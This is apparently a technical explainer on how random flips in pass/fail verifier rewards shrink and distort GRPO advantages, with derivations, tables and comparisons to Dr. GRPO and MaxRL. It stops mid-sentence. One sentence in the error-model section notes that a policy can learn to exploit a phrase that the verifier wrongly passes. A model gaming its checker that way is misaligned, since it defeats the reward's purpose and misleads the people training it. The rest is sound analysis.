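# Symmetric Flip Noise on Pass/Fail Rewards in GRPO Training

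## How GRPO turns pass/fail verdicts into advantages

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm for training large language models, mostly on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. The model writes several answers to the same question, a checker marks each one pass or fail, and the training program then makes the passing answers more likely and the failing ones less likely. Checkers make mistakes, and the simplest model of those mistakes is symmetric flip noise, in which every verdict has the same chance of being inverted, whether the answer is correct or wrong.

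The wider practice is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, traces the term to Tülu 3, a published recipe for training language models after pretraining. In the older approach, a second neural network learned human preferences and scored each answer. Verifiable rewards replace that network with a direct check. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) distinguishes checks that compare a final answer with a reference answer, checks that run generated code, and checks of simple constraints such as output format.

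The prompt is the text of the question, and a completion is one full answer from the model. The verifier is the program or model that gives a completion a reward of 1 (pass) or 0 (fail). The pass rate p is the true share of the current model's completions for a prompt that are correct, so a model that solves a problem a quarter of the time has p = 0.25 on it.

### From verdicts to an update

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the probability of a completion is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For each completion, policy gradient training computes the direction to move the model's parameters that would make the completion more probable, then takes a step along it. The completion's advantage, which measures how much better it did than some baseline, sets the length of the step, and a negative advantage reverses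 the direction.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the standard method before GRPO, gets the baseline from a second model that learns to predict rewards and is typically about as large as the model being trained. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang et al., 2024) introduced GRPO to remove the need for this second model. GRPO samples several completions for the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline.

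One round of GRPO on one prompt runs as follows, in the four steps that Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, set out:

1. Sample G completions from the current model. Together they form a group. Shao and colleagues used G = 64, and smaller groups of 8 or 16 are common.
2. Run the verifier on each completion to get rewards r₁, …, r_G.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward from each reward and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the normalized advantage:

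 Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

4. Update the parameters θ, with x for the prompt, yᵢ for the completions, π for the model's probabilities and η for the step size:

 Δθ = η · (1/G) · Σ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

The updated model then generates the next batch of completions. Every token in a completion receives the same advantage, so a correct final answer also reinforces any unnecessary steps before it.

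### The two values an advantage can take

With pass/fail rewards, the normalized advantage has only two possible values in any group, and they depend only on how many completions passed. Suppose the verifier passes k of the G completions. The mean reward is k/G. Since 0 and 1 are their own squares, the mean of the squared rewards is also k/G, which makes the variance k/G − (k/G)² and the standard deviation √(k(G − k)) / G. Substituting into step 3:

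- a pass gets (1 − k/G) / std = √((G − k)/k)
- a fail gets (0 − k/G) / std = −√(k/(G − k))

Mroueh derives the same expressions in the limit of very large groups, with the pass rate p in place of k/G. *When Right Meets Wrong* (Li, Lan and Qi, 2026) gives the version for a finite group.

Take G = 8 and k = 2. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each pass gets 0.75/0.433 = 1.73 and each fail gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The two passes add up to 3.46 and the six fails to −3.46, and the two sides always cancel in this way. The other values of k give:

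| Passes out of 8 | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 3 | 1.29 | −0.77 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 5 | 0.77 | −1.29 |
| 6 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

The rarer verdict carries the larger advantage. On a hard prompt, GRPO strongly reinforces the few successes and lightly penalizes the many failures; on an easy prompt it does the reverse. Cheng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Group Entropy-Controlled Policy Optimization*, observed this in the first batch of a training run with 16 completions per prompt. Physics prompts, where the model was right 48% of the time, produced nearly symmetric advantages. Instruction-following prompts, at 16%, produced a heap of small negative advantages and a few large positive ones. (A group with a pass share of exactly 16% would give 2.29 and −0.44.)

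The only passing response in a group of G gets an advantage of √(G − 1), which is 2.65 for a group of 8 and 7.94 for the groups of 64 in the original GRPO experiments. It matters whether that verdict is correct because it carries so much weight.

In the top and bottom rows of the table, all the verdicts in the group agree, so every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero. Gupta and Joshi note that such groups are common even with a correct verifier. Some training recipes discard them. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), for example, keeps only groups with at least one pass and one fail.

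Implementations also differ in whether they divide by G or G − 1 when computing the standard deviation. Dividing by G − 1 shrinks every advantage in a group of 8 by about 6%, turning 1.73 and −0.58 into 1.62 and −0.54, but leaves their signs and proportions the same.

### Scaling and shifting the rewards changes nothing

Normalization has a consequence that matters a good deal for noise. Suppose someone multiplies every reward in a group by a positive constant c and then adds a constant d to each. The mean becomes c · mean + d. The standard deviation becomes c · std, because adding a constant does not affect spread. The new advantage is therefore

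(c·rᵢ + d − c·mean − d) / (c·std) = (rᵢ − mean) / std,

which is the old advantage. Scoring answers −1 and +1 instead of 0 and 1 is one such change, with c = 2 and d = −1. In the group with two passes out of eight, the mean is now −0.5 and the standard deviation 0.866, and the advantages are again 1.73 and −0.58.

*SetGRPO* (2026) tests this property numerically and reports that four different scalings and shifts, applied to fixed groups of responses, changed none of the tested method's decisions. A negative c reverses the sign of every advantage. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, point out that the same cancellation applies to linear correction, which undoes noise by rescaling and shifting the observed rewards.

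GRPO's advantages are unaffected by scaling and shifting the rewards only when every realized reward in a group undergoes the same change. Flip noise scales and shifts the rewards on average, as shown below, but an individual flip changes one completion's reward and leaves the others alone. It changes which completions count as passes and, through k, the size of every advantage in the group. The algebra above is therefore not enough to determine the effect of noise, which requires averaging the normalized advantages themselves.

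### Dr. GRPO, the KL penalty and clipping

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation or by the length of the completion. They object to dividing by the standard deviation because it gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. With two passes out of eight, Dr. GRPO's advantages are 0.75 for a pass and −0.25 for a fail. Adding a constant to the rewards still has no effect, but doubling the rewards now doubles the advantages.

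The KL penalty, weighted by a coefficient β, penalizes the model for moving away from a reference model, usually the one that training started from. Shao and colleagues set β to 0.04. Liu and colleagues dropped the penalty, arguing that a rule-based verifier, unlike a learned reward model, does not lose accuracy as the model drifts. The normalization in step 3 does not apply to the penalty, so smaller advantages give the penalty relatively more influence.

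Clipping limits how much one batch of completions can change the model. The training program divides each token's new probability by its probability when the model sampled it. For completions with positive advantages, the program stops raising a token's probability once this ratio exceeds an upper limit, and for those with negative advantages, it stops lowering the probability once the ratio falls below a lower limit. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, used limits of 0.80 and 1.28. *CorrGRPO* (2026) observes that, at a given ratio, the size of the advantage doesn't affect whether clipping applies. When there is only one update per batch, as in the original GRPO experiments, the ratio is still 1 at the moment of the update, so clipping has no effect.

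### A model of verifier errors

Real verifiers err in both directions, which the description so far has ignored. A checker that compares strings can reject a correct answer because it is written differently from the reference. Plesner and colleagues give the example of 1/e² − 1/6, which equals the reference answer (6 − e²)/(6e²). A program with a bug can also pass because no test exercises the bug. Gupta and Joshi cite work on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, in which expanding the tests 80-fold lowered measured success rates by as much as 19.3 to 28.9%.

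Under symmetric flip noise, the verifier inverts each correct verdict with probability e, the flip rate, independently for each completion. The observed pass rate q is the share of completions that the noisy verifier marks as pass. It combines correct completions whose verdicts survive with wrong completions whose verdicts flip:

q = (1 − e)·p + e·(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)·p

The general model lets the two kinds of error have different rates. The false positive rate (FPR) is the probability that a wrong completion gets a pass. The false negative rate (FNR) is the probability that a correct completion gets a fail. Then

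q = FPR + (1 − FPR − FNR)·p

The factor in front of p is the discrimination J = 1 − FPR − FNR, which statisticians call Youden's index. It equals the probability that a correct completion passes minus the probability that a wrong one does. A perfect verifier has J = 1. At J = 0 the verdict carries no information about correctness, and below zero a wrong completion is more likely to pass than a correct one. Under symmetric noise, J = 1 − 2e, so it reaches zero when half the verdicts flip.

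For a single completion, the expected observed reward is FPR if the completion is wrong and FPR + J if it is correct. On average, then, noise scales the reward by J and shifts it by FPR. The formula assumes that the chance of an error depends only on whether the completion is correct. A verifier that passes every wrong completion containing a particular phrase breaks this assumption, and the model can learn to use the phrase.

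On hard prompts, even mild noise can cause most passes to go to wrong completions while the verifier still distinguishes correct from wrong completions well. For example, with p = 0.05 and a flip rate of 10%, 4.5% of all completions are correct and pass, while 9.5% are wrong and pass, so about two thirds of passes go to wrong completions. Yet a correct completion has a 90% chance of passing and a wrong one has a 10% chance, so J is 0.8.

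The literature is similarly split. Gupta and Joshi found that some studies conclude an imperfect verifier is good enough, while others conclude noisy data is destructive. Rad and colleagues ask whether noise only slows learning or can change where it ends up, which they frame as a choice between rate and fate. For advantages, the question is whether random flips change the average direction in which GRPO pushes a correct completion, the size of that push (measured by the attenuation factor, the expected noisy advantage divided by the clean one), or both.

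## The average effect of random flips on the advantage

Random flips shrink GRPO's advantages on average but don't change their average sign, as long as the verifier flips fewer than half of its verdicts. A correct completion still gets a positive advantage on average, and a wrong one a negative advantage. The reduction depends on the flip rate e and the pass rate p. When the model solves a prompt in half of its attempts, a 10% flip rate reduces the average advantage by 20%. When it solves the prompt once in a hundred attempts, the same flip rate reduces the average advantage by about three quarters.

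### Expected advantages in a large group

The derivation is easiest for a group so large that its mean and standard deviation hardly vary between samples. It takes four steps.

1. Start from the expected reward of a single completion, which flips scale by 1 − 2e and shift by e. With r* for the true reward (1 or 0) and r for the observed one:

 E[r | r*] = e + (1 − 2e)·r*

2. Find the mean and standard deviation of the group. The mean is the observed pass rate, q = e + (1 − 2e)p, and because the observed rewards are still zeros and ones, the standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)).

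3. Subtract the mean from each expected reward:

 - correct: (1 − e) − q = (1 − 2e)(1 − p)
 - wrong: e − q = −(1 − 2e)p

4. Divide by the standard deviation:

 - E[A | correct] = (1 − 2e)(1 − p) / √(q(1 − q))
 - E[A | wrong] = −(1 − 2e)p / √(q(1 − q))

El Mansouri and colleagues derive the same expressions for unequal error rates, with J in place of 1 − 2e. When e = 0, q equals p and the expressions reduce to the clean advantages, √((1 − p)/p) and −√(p/(1 − p)).

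When p = 0.25, the clean advantages are 1.73 for a pass and −0.58 for a fail. With 10% flips, q is 0.30, and the advantages become 1.53 and −0.65. A correct completion passes nine times in ten, so its average advantage is 0.9 × 1.53 − 0.1 × 0.65 = 1.31. A wrong completion passes one time in ten, so its average is 0.1 × 1.53 − 0.9 × 0.65 = −0.44. Both averages are 76% of their clean values.

The average advantages keep their signs even on hard prompts where most passes go to wrong completions, as in the earlier example with p = 0.05 and 10% flips. There are nineteen wrong completions for every correct one. Each wrong completion passes with probability 0.1 and gets 2.48, or fails with probability 0.9 and gets −0.40, which averages to −0.12. Each correct completion averages 2.19. GRPO therefore still pushes wrong completions down and correct ones up on average, but the average advantages are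 about half their clean values of −0.23 and 4.36.

At e = 0.5, both expected advantages are zero, because 1 − 2e is zero. When e is above 0.5, they change sign, and GRPO on average reinforces wrong completions.

### The attenuation factor

Dividing the expected noisy advantage by the clean one gives the same ratio for correct and wrong completions. This is the attenuation factor:

a = (1 − 2e) · √(p(1 − p)) / √(q(1 − q))

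The first part, 1 − 2e, is the rescaling of the expected rewards, which is the same on every prompt.

The rest of the formula comes from the change in the observed pass rate. Flips pull it toward one half, since q − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½). Pass/fail rewards vary most when half of them are passes, so GRPO divides by a larger standard deviation than it would with correct verdicts. At p = 0.5, flips don't change the pass rate and a is exactly 1 − 2e, while at any other p it is smaller. At p = 0.1 with 10% flips, the rescaling contributes a factor of 0.80 and the larger standard deviation a factor of 0.78, for a product of 0.62. At p = 0.01 with the same flip rate, the larger standard deviation contributes a factor of 0.32, so it reduces the advantage far more than the rescaling does.

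| Flip rate e | p = 0.5 | p = 0.25 or 0.75 | p = 0.1 or 0.9 | p = 0.05 or 0.95 | p = 0.01 or 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

Very small flip rates matter at the edges of the table. With p = 0.01 and 1% flips, a is 0.70, and wrong completions that pass are as common as correct completions that pass. Each group makes up 0.99% of all completions.

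An identity in the proofs of El Mansouri and colleagues explains why extreme prompts suffer most. Under symmetric noise, the variance of the observed rewards splits into two terms:

q(1 − q) = (1 − 2e)² · p(1 − p) + e(1 − e)

The term (1 − 2e)² · p(1 − p) is the variance from some completions being correct and others wrong. The term e(1 − e) is the variance the flips add, and it is the same on every prompt. As p approaches 0 or 1, the first term vanishes, leaving only the variance from flips. With 10% flips, the standard deviation is always at least √0.09 = 0.3, even at p = 0.01, where the clean standard deviation is only about 0.1.

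### The factor as a correlation

The attenuation factor is also the correlation between the true and the observed reward. The covariance of two quantities is the mean of their product minus the product of their means. Here the product r*·r equals 1 only when a completion is correct and passes, which happens with probability (1 − e)p, so

Cov(r*, r) = (1 − e)p − pq = (1 − 2e) · p(1 − p)

Dividing by the standard deviations of the true reward, √(p(1 − p)), and the observed reward, √(q(1 − q)), gives a.

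This is why the same ratio applies to correct and wrong completions. A normalized advantage measures how many standard deviations a reward is from the mean. If the true reward is *z* standard deviations from the mean of the true rewards, the observed reward is, on average, *a* × *z* standard deviations from the mean of the observed rewards.

The square of a correlation is the share of variance that one quantity explains in the other. With 10% flips, correctness explains 64% of the variance in the observed verdicts at p = 0.5, 39% at p = 0.1 and under 7% at p = 0.01. The discrimination J is 0.8 in all three cases because it depends only on how the verifier treats a correct or a wrong completion, while a also depends on the share of the model's completions that are correct.

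Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting*, arrived at the same expression while looking for something else. They worried about correct answers that rest on flawed reasoning, modeled them as symmetric flips, and asked what weight w would bring the noisy advantages in a group closest to the clean ones. Both kinds of advantage have mean 0 and variance 1, so the expected squared difference between w times the noisy advantage and the clean advantage is

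w² − 2wa + 1,

which is smallest at w = a. The weight never exceeds 1 − 2e, and it is largest for groups with equal numbers of passes and fails. Shen and colleagues read it as a measure of how far to trust a group.

Multiplying the noisy advantages by a reduces the random error in each update but does not restore the lost average. The noisy advantages are already a times the clean ones on average, so the weighting leaves a² times the clean ones. At p = 0.1 with 10% flips, that is 39% instead of 62%.

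### Whether normalization cancels the shrinkage

Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, argues that the factor 1 − 2e has no effect on GRPO, which would explain why a small model trained with 10% flips did about as well as one trained with correct verdicts. Hou combines the formula in step 1 above with the fact that scaling and shifting all the rewards leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged. Hou concludes that normalization removes both the e and the 1 − 2e exactly, leaving only the extra variance from the flips.

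Subtracting the group mean removes the added e, because e raises every expected reward and the mean by the same amount.

The factor 1 − 2e does not cancel, because the standard deviation does not shrink by the same factor as the numerator. At p = 0.1 with 10% flips, correct completions have an expected reward of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.1, so the standard deviation of the expected rewards is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. But GRPO normalizes the actual verdicts, which are zeros and ones with a standard deviation of 0.38.

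Hou's argument applies to a verifier that gives every correct completion 0.9 and every wrong one 0.1. Its rewards are a scaled and shifted copy of the true rewards, so its advantages equal the clean advantages. A verifier that flips individual verdicts has the same expected rewards but much smaller expected advantages.

Plesner and colleagues analyzed another process with the same expected rewards, which inverts every verdict in a group with a single probability e. This turns each reward r into 1 − r, which leaves the standard deviation unchanged and reverses the sign of every advantage. With 10% flips, nine groups in ten have the clean advantages and one in ten has their negatives, so the average is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 times the clean advantage at any pass rate.

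Here are the three processes side by side for p = 0.1 and e = 0.1. In each, the expected reward is 0.9 for a correct completion and 0.1 for a wrong one.

| How the verifier scores | Standard deviation of rewards in a large group | Expected advantage relative to clean |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.9 for correct and 0.1 for wrong | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Inverts 10% of groups as a whole | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Inverts 10% of verdicts independently | 0.38 | 0.62 |

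In every row, the last column is 0.8 × 0.3 divided by the standard deviation. Plesner and colleagues state that GRPO normalizes each realized set of rewards separately, and that the average of the normalized rewards generally differs from the result of normalizing the average rewards.

El Mansouri and colleagues prove the matching result for the gradient. For GRPO, the expected noisy gradient on a prompt equals the clean gradient times J and times the ratio of the clean to the noisy standard deviation. Under symmetric noise, J times this ratio equals a. Their proof treats the mean and standard deviation as constants when differentiating, as GRPO does. Gupta and Joshi make the same distinction in their survey, where scaling by J is exact if the algorithm only subtracts the mean, and dividing by the standard deviation adds another factor.

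Hou describes the variance that remains after the supposed cancellation as a second-order effect. Its effect on the average advantage is in fact proportional to e when e is small. For flip rates well below p(1 − p),

a ≈ 1 − e / (2p(1 − p))

At p = 0.5 this is 1 − 2e, the very factor that was supposed to cancel. At p = 0.1 it is about 1 − 5.6e. Hou plots 1 − 2e as the loss that normalization would undo, but for GRPO it is the best case, and prompts away from p = 0.5 lose more. (Hou also appeals to Adam, an optimizer that ignores the overall scale of the gradient, but Adam can only remove a factor that all prompts share, and a differs from prompt to prompt.)

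### Weight across prompts, and other ways to normalize

Because a is smallest on very hard and very easy prompts, noise also changes how much each prompt counts in training. Averaged over completions, the update on one prompt has a simple form. All correct completions share one expected advantage and all wrong completions share another. Write ∇p for the direction in parameter space that raises the pass rate fastest. Making correct completions more probable moves the model along ∇p, and making wrong ones more probable moves it along −∇p. The average update is therefore

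(E[A | correct] − E[A | wrong]) · ∇p

The difference in brackets acts as the prompt's weight. By step 4, it equals (1 − 2e) / √(q(1 − q)). This matches the result of Rad and colleagues, who write the weight as J divided by the standard deviation of the noisy rewards.

Without noise the weight is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2.0 at p = 0.5 and 10.1 at p = 0.01, so GRPO gives the hard prompt five times the weight of the medium one. With 10% flips the weights are 1.6 and 2.6, a ratio of 1.6, and with 30% flips the ratio is 1.09. Noise thus removes most of the extra weight that GRPO gives to prompts with pass rates near 0 or 1. Liu and colleagues dropped the standard deviation in Dr. GRPO because of this extra weight. El Mansouri and colleagues observe a similar flattening in their lower bound on how much one update improves the model. The bound contains a penalty that grows steeply as the pass rate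 nears 0 or 1, and flips make it less steep because they keep the standard deviation away from zero.

Weights of this kind can also be used to compare GRPO with other methods. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists them for several training objectives and proposes a method called MaxRL, which subtracts the group mean from each reward and divides by the group mean instead of the standard deviation. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the pass rate p, while maximum likelihood, the usual objective in supervised learning, would maximize log p. The gradient of log p is ∇p/p, so MaxRL approximates it by dividing by the group mean, and the approximation improves as the group grows.

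With noisy verdicts, each method behaves as though it were training on a task whose pass rate is q. If its clean weight is w(p), its average update is w(q)·∇q. Since q = e + (1 − 2e)p, the gradient ∇q equals (1 − 2e)·∇p. The attenuation is therefore (1 − 2e)·w(q)/w(p) for any of these methods:

| Method | Divides by | Clean weight | Attenuation | p = 0.1, e = 0.1 | p = 0.5, e = 0.1 | p = 0.9, e = 0.1 |
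|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | nothing | 1 | 1 − 2e | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| GRPO | standard deviation | 1/√(p(1 − p)) | a | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| MaxRL | mean | 1/p | (1 − 2e)p/q | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.88 |

For Dr. GRPO, El Mansouri and colleagues prove that the factor is exactly J, which equals 1 − 2e for symmetric flips. The proof does not require a large group because subtracting the group mean is linear, so the expected advantage depends only on the expected rewards.

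Flips reduce MaxRL's weight more than GRPO's on hard prompts and less on easy ones. MaxRL divides by the observed pass rate q, which flips raise when p is below 0.5 and lower when p is above 0.5. The larger divisor shrinks the weight further on hard prompts, while the smaller divisor on easy prompts makes up for part of the rescaling. At p = 0.01 with 10% flips, q is 0.108, nearly 11 times p, and MaxRL keeps 7% of its clean weight while GRPO keeps 26%.

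A small factor does not mean a weak push, however, because the methods start from very different clean weights. On that same prompt, MaxRL's weight falls from 100 to 7.4, GRPO's from 10.1 to 2.6 and Dr. GRPO's from 1 to 0.8. MaxRL still emphasizes the hard prompt most, both in absolute terms and relative to a prompt with p = 0.5. (The figure of 100 needs a very large group. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* shows that the clean weight cannot exceed roughly the number of completions per prompt.)

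A training batch contains many prompts, and its average gradient is the sum of their contributions. Under Dr. GRPO, flips multiply every contribution by the same factor, 1 − 2e, so the batch gradient keeps the direction it would have without flips, and a larger learning rate could restore its length. Under GRPO and MaxRL, each prompt's contribution still points toward a higher pass rate on that prompt, but the contributions shrink by different amounts. The batch gradient therefore turns toward the prompts whose contributions shrink least, which for GRPO are those that the model solves about half the time.

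## What flips do inside a single group

The attenuation factor is an average over many groups, but the training program computes each update from one set of verdicts, each of which the verifier has either flipped or left alone. The advantage a completion actually receives, called the realized advantage, can therefore have the wrong sign even when the expected advantage has the right one.

### One flip among eight completions

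Take the group of eight with two correct completions again. With a 10% flip rate, the verifier makes no mistake in 43% of such groups, one mistake in 38%, and two or more in 19%. A single mistake has these effects:

| What the verifier does | Passes | Advantages of the two correct completions | Advantages of the six wrong completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistake | 2 | 1.73 and 1.73 | −0.58 each |
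| Passes one wrong completion | 3 | 1.29 and 1.29 | 1.29 for the false pass, −0.77 for the other five |
| Fails one correct completion | 1 | 2.65 and −0.38 | −0.38 each |

*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists the same realized values, along with those for groups of up to 256.

GRPO pushes the flipped completion in the wrong direction. The advantages of the other seven change in size but keep their signs, because in a mixed group (one with at least one pass and one fail) every pass has a positive advantage and every fail a negative one. A false pass lowers the advantage of the two real successes, while a false fail raises the advantage of the remaining success.

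With pass/fail rewards, a completion's advantage in a mixed group has the wrong sign exactly when the verifier got that completion wrong. With graded scores, a small error can flip the sign only if it moves the completion across the group mean. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, studied language models that score travel plans for several people at once. They modeled the scoring errors as Gaussian and derived the probability that the advantage has the right sign for a response one standard deviation from the group mean. When the errors vary as much as the true scores, their formula gives 86% for a group of eight.

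Hou estimates that one flipped verdict moves a group's contribution by about an eighth of a reward unit, but that figure is the change in the group mean. The flipped completion's own advantage changes by 1.87 if a wrong completion passes and by 2.11 if a correct one fails. Shen and colleagues add up the absolute changes in advantage over the whole group and find that a single false pass causes the largest total change in unbalanced groups, so their method gives those groups less weight. By that measure, a false pass shifts the advantages by 3.7 in the example group, compared with 4.2 if only one completion were correct and 5.3 if none were.

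The group's overall signal is more reliable than the advantage of any single completion. The combined advantage of the two correct completions is 3.46 with no flips, 2.58 after one false pass and 2.27 after one false fail. It is positive whenever correct completions pass at a higher rate than wrong ones. With 10% flips, it is positive in 98.7% of draws, negative in 0.5% and zero in the rest. With 30% flips, it is positive in 80% and negative in 11%.

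### The exact expected advantage

The large-group derivation treated the mean and standard deviation as fixed. In a group of eight, every flip changes both, so the standard deviation depends on the same verdicts it is used to normalize. The expected advantages still have the correct sign, and a short argument gives their exact size.

Suppose c of the G completions are correct, with at least one correct and one wrong. The derivation assumes that rewards are 0 or 1, that the verifier errs independently on each completion, and that within the group every correct completion has the same FNR and every wrong one the same FPR. Let s(k) = √(k(G − k))/G be the standard deviation of the group's rewards when k completions pass.

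1. Pick one correct completion i and one wrong completion j. The group mean cancels from the difference between their advantages:

 Aᵢ − Aⱼ = (rᵢ − rⱼ) / s(k)

2. This difference is zero unless the two verdicts differ. With probability (1 − FNR)(1 − FPR), the verifier is right about both, and rᵢ − rⱼ = 1. With probability FNR · FPR, it is wrong about both, and rᵢ − rⱼ = −1. Either way the pair contributes exactly one pass. If M of the other G − 2 completions pass, the standard deviation is s(1 + M) in both cases.

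3. The expected gap is therefore

 E[Aᵢ − Aⱼ] = [(1 − FNR)(1 − FPR) − FNR · FPR] · E[1/s(1 + M)] = J · E[1/s(1 + M)],

 because the products of FNR and FPR cancel and leave 1 − FNR − FPR.

4. All correct completions have the same expected advantage, and so do all wrong ones. The advantages in a group sum to zero. These two facts split the gap into (G − c)/G of its size for each correct completion and −c/G for each wrong one. The clean advantages split in the same proportions, with a gap of 1/s(c).

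The expected noisy advantages are thus the clean advantages multiplied by a single number,

m = J · s(c) · E[1/s(1 + M)],

which is positive whenever J is.

Setting aside one correct and one wrong completion from the example group leaves one correct and five wrong. With 10% flips, the total number of passes, 1 + M, is 1 with probability 6%, 2 with probability 56%, 3 with probability 30% and 4 with probability 7%, and rarely more. The average of 1/s is 2.26, compared with 2.31 without noise. The multiple is therefore 0.8 × 2.26/2.31 = 0.78, which gives a correct completion an average advantage of 1.35 and a wrong one −0.45.

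The same calculation for other groups of eight gives slightly more than the large-group formula does at the matching pass rate:

| Correct completions out of 8 | Exact, e = 0.1 | Large-group formula, e = 0.1 | Exact, e = 0.3 | Large-group formula, e = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 7 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| 3 or 5 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.40 |

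The excess arises because the number of passes varies from draw to draw, and 1/s rises faster toward the extremes than it falls toward the middle.

The proof works for any divisor that depends only on the number of passes. The result therefore also holds for implementations that divide by G − 1 in the standard deviation or add a tiny constant to it, and for MaxRL, which divides by the group mean.

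The multiple is always below 1 when there is noise. Normalization gives the advantages in every mixed group a mean square of exactly 1, so the G advantages form a vector of length √G. Averaging different vectors of the same length gives a shorter vector. Hou's exact cancellation would require a multiple of 1, which is possible only if every draw of the verdicts produced the same advantages.

### Small groups and hard prompts

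Group size matters much more for prompts that the model almost never solves. The attenuation factor of 0.26 at p = 0.01 with 10% flips applies to very large groups, where a correct completion has a clean advantage of 9.95. In a group of eight, a correct completion on such a prompt is nearly always the only one, and its clean advantage is just 2.65, so flips have less advantage to remove. When a group has one correct completion, that completion keeps on average 70% of its clean advantage in a group of eight and 33% in a group of 64.

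*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) derives the exact GRPO update for a prompt, averaged over all the groups the model might produce, assuming a correct verifier. The derivation fixes the number of other completions in the group that pass, then subtracts the advantage a completion would get by failing from the advantage it would get by passing. Averaging this difference over the possible numbers of other passes gives the prompt's weight, κ(p), and the average update is κ(p) · ∇p. In large groups, this amounts to gradient ascent on 2·arcsin(√p).

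Their argument also applies to independent flips, with q in place of p. The average update becomes κ(q) · ∇q, or J · κ(q) · ∇p. On a single prompt, GRPO therefore climbs a function of q, and q rises with p as long as J is positive. In groups of eight with 10% flips, the average update keeps 80% of the size it would have without flips at p = 0.5, 74% at p = 0.1 and 71% at p = 0.01. In very large groups, it keeps 80%, 62% and 26%, respectively.

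### Updates from groups with nothing to teach

Small groups can still reinforce wrong completions on hard prompts, although their average behavior seems to make them a good defense against flips. With correct verdicts, a group of eight wrong completions produces no update. With 10% flips, at least one of the eight passes 57% of the time (1 − 0.9⁸). A lone false pass gets an advantage of 2.65 and the other seven completions get −0.38, the same values as when one completion is actually correct.

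Each of the eight wrong answers is equally likely to receive the false pass, and the advantages sum to zero, so each answer's expected advantage is zero. But any single update still strongly reinforces the wrong answer that received the pass.

The opposite case is a group of eight correct completions in which the verifier fails one. In *Luck Is Not Skill*, Sakib (2026) calculated how often verifier errors create false reward differences in such a group, for a language model agent that does office tasks with software tools. With eight attempts per task, the probability is 15% at a 2% error rate, 34% at 5% and 57% at 10%. When one attempt is falsely failed, it gets an advantage of −2.47 and the other seven get 0.35 each. These values are slightly smaller in magnitude than those above because Sakib divides by G − 1 when computing the standard deviation.

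On hard prompts these groups can outnumber the informative ones. At p = 0.05, two thirds of groups of eight contain no correct completion, and with 10% flips, such groups make up 54% of those that produce an update. Hou describes a more extreme case, a prompt format under which a small model answered 0.08% of grade-school math questions correctly. Hou estimated that only about 40 of the 6,400 groups in a training run would have had any gradient, and so chose another format. If the verifier had flipped 10% of its verdicts, noise alone would have produced updates in about 3,600 of the remaining groups.

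Recipes that discard uniform groups (all passes or all fails) do not remove these, since the false pass makes the group mixed. Filtering also does not reverse the expected advantages. For a given number of correct completions, uniform groups contribute zero, so removing them scales up all the expected advantages by the same factor. It does change the relative weight of groups with different numbers of correct completions. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) derives the average advantages over the remaining groups, assuming correct verdicts and no division by the standard deviation. At p = 0.05 with groups of eight, its formula gives a fail an average advantage of −0.145, compared with −0.05 in a very large group. The difference comes mostly from dropping the groups in which fails would have received zero advantage.

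### The cost in samples

Normalization keeps the overall size of the advantages fixed, but noise turns part of them into random error. In the example group with 10% flips, the expected advantages have a mean square of 0.78², or 0.61, and nearly all of the remaining 0.39 is random error. A larger learning rate would enlarge both parts equally, but averaging over more groups reduces the error without changing the expected part. This averaging is the sound part of Hou's explanation of why training tolerates flips. Each update in those runs averaged over 32 groups, and training continued for 80 updates.

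A rough calculation gives the extra averaging that noise requires. Over N groups, the expected parts add up in proportion to a · N, while the random errors partly cancel and grow in proportion to √N. Their ratio is proportional to a · √N, so keeping it at its value without flips takes 1/a² times as many groups. At p = 0.5, that is about 1.6 times as many with 10% flips and 6 times as many with 30% flips.

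In small groups, the random error does not stay the same size, because flips turn uniform groups into mixed ones. If the error grows with the share of groups that are mixed, the requirement for groups of eight with 10% flips is:

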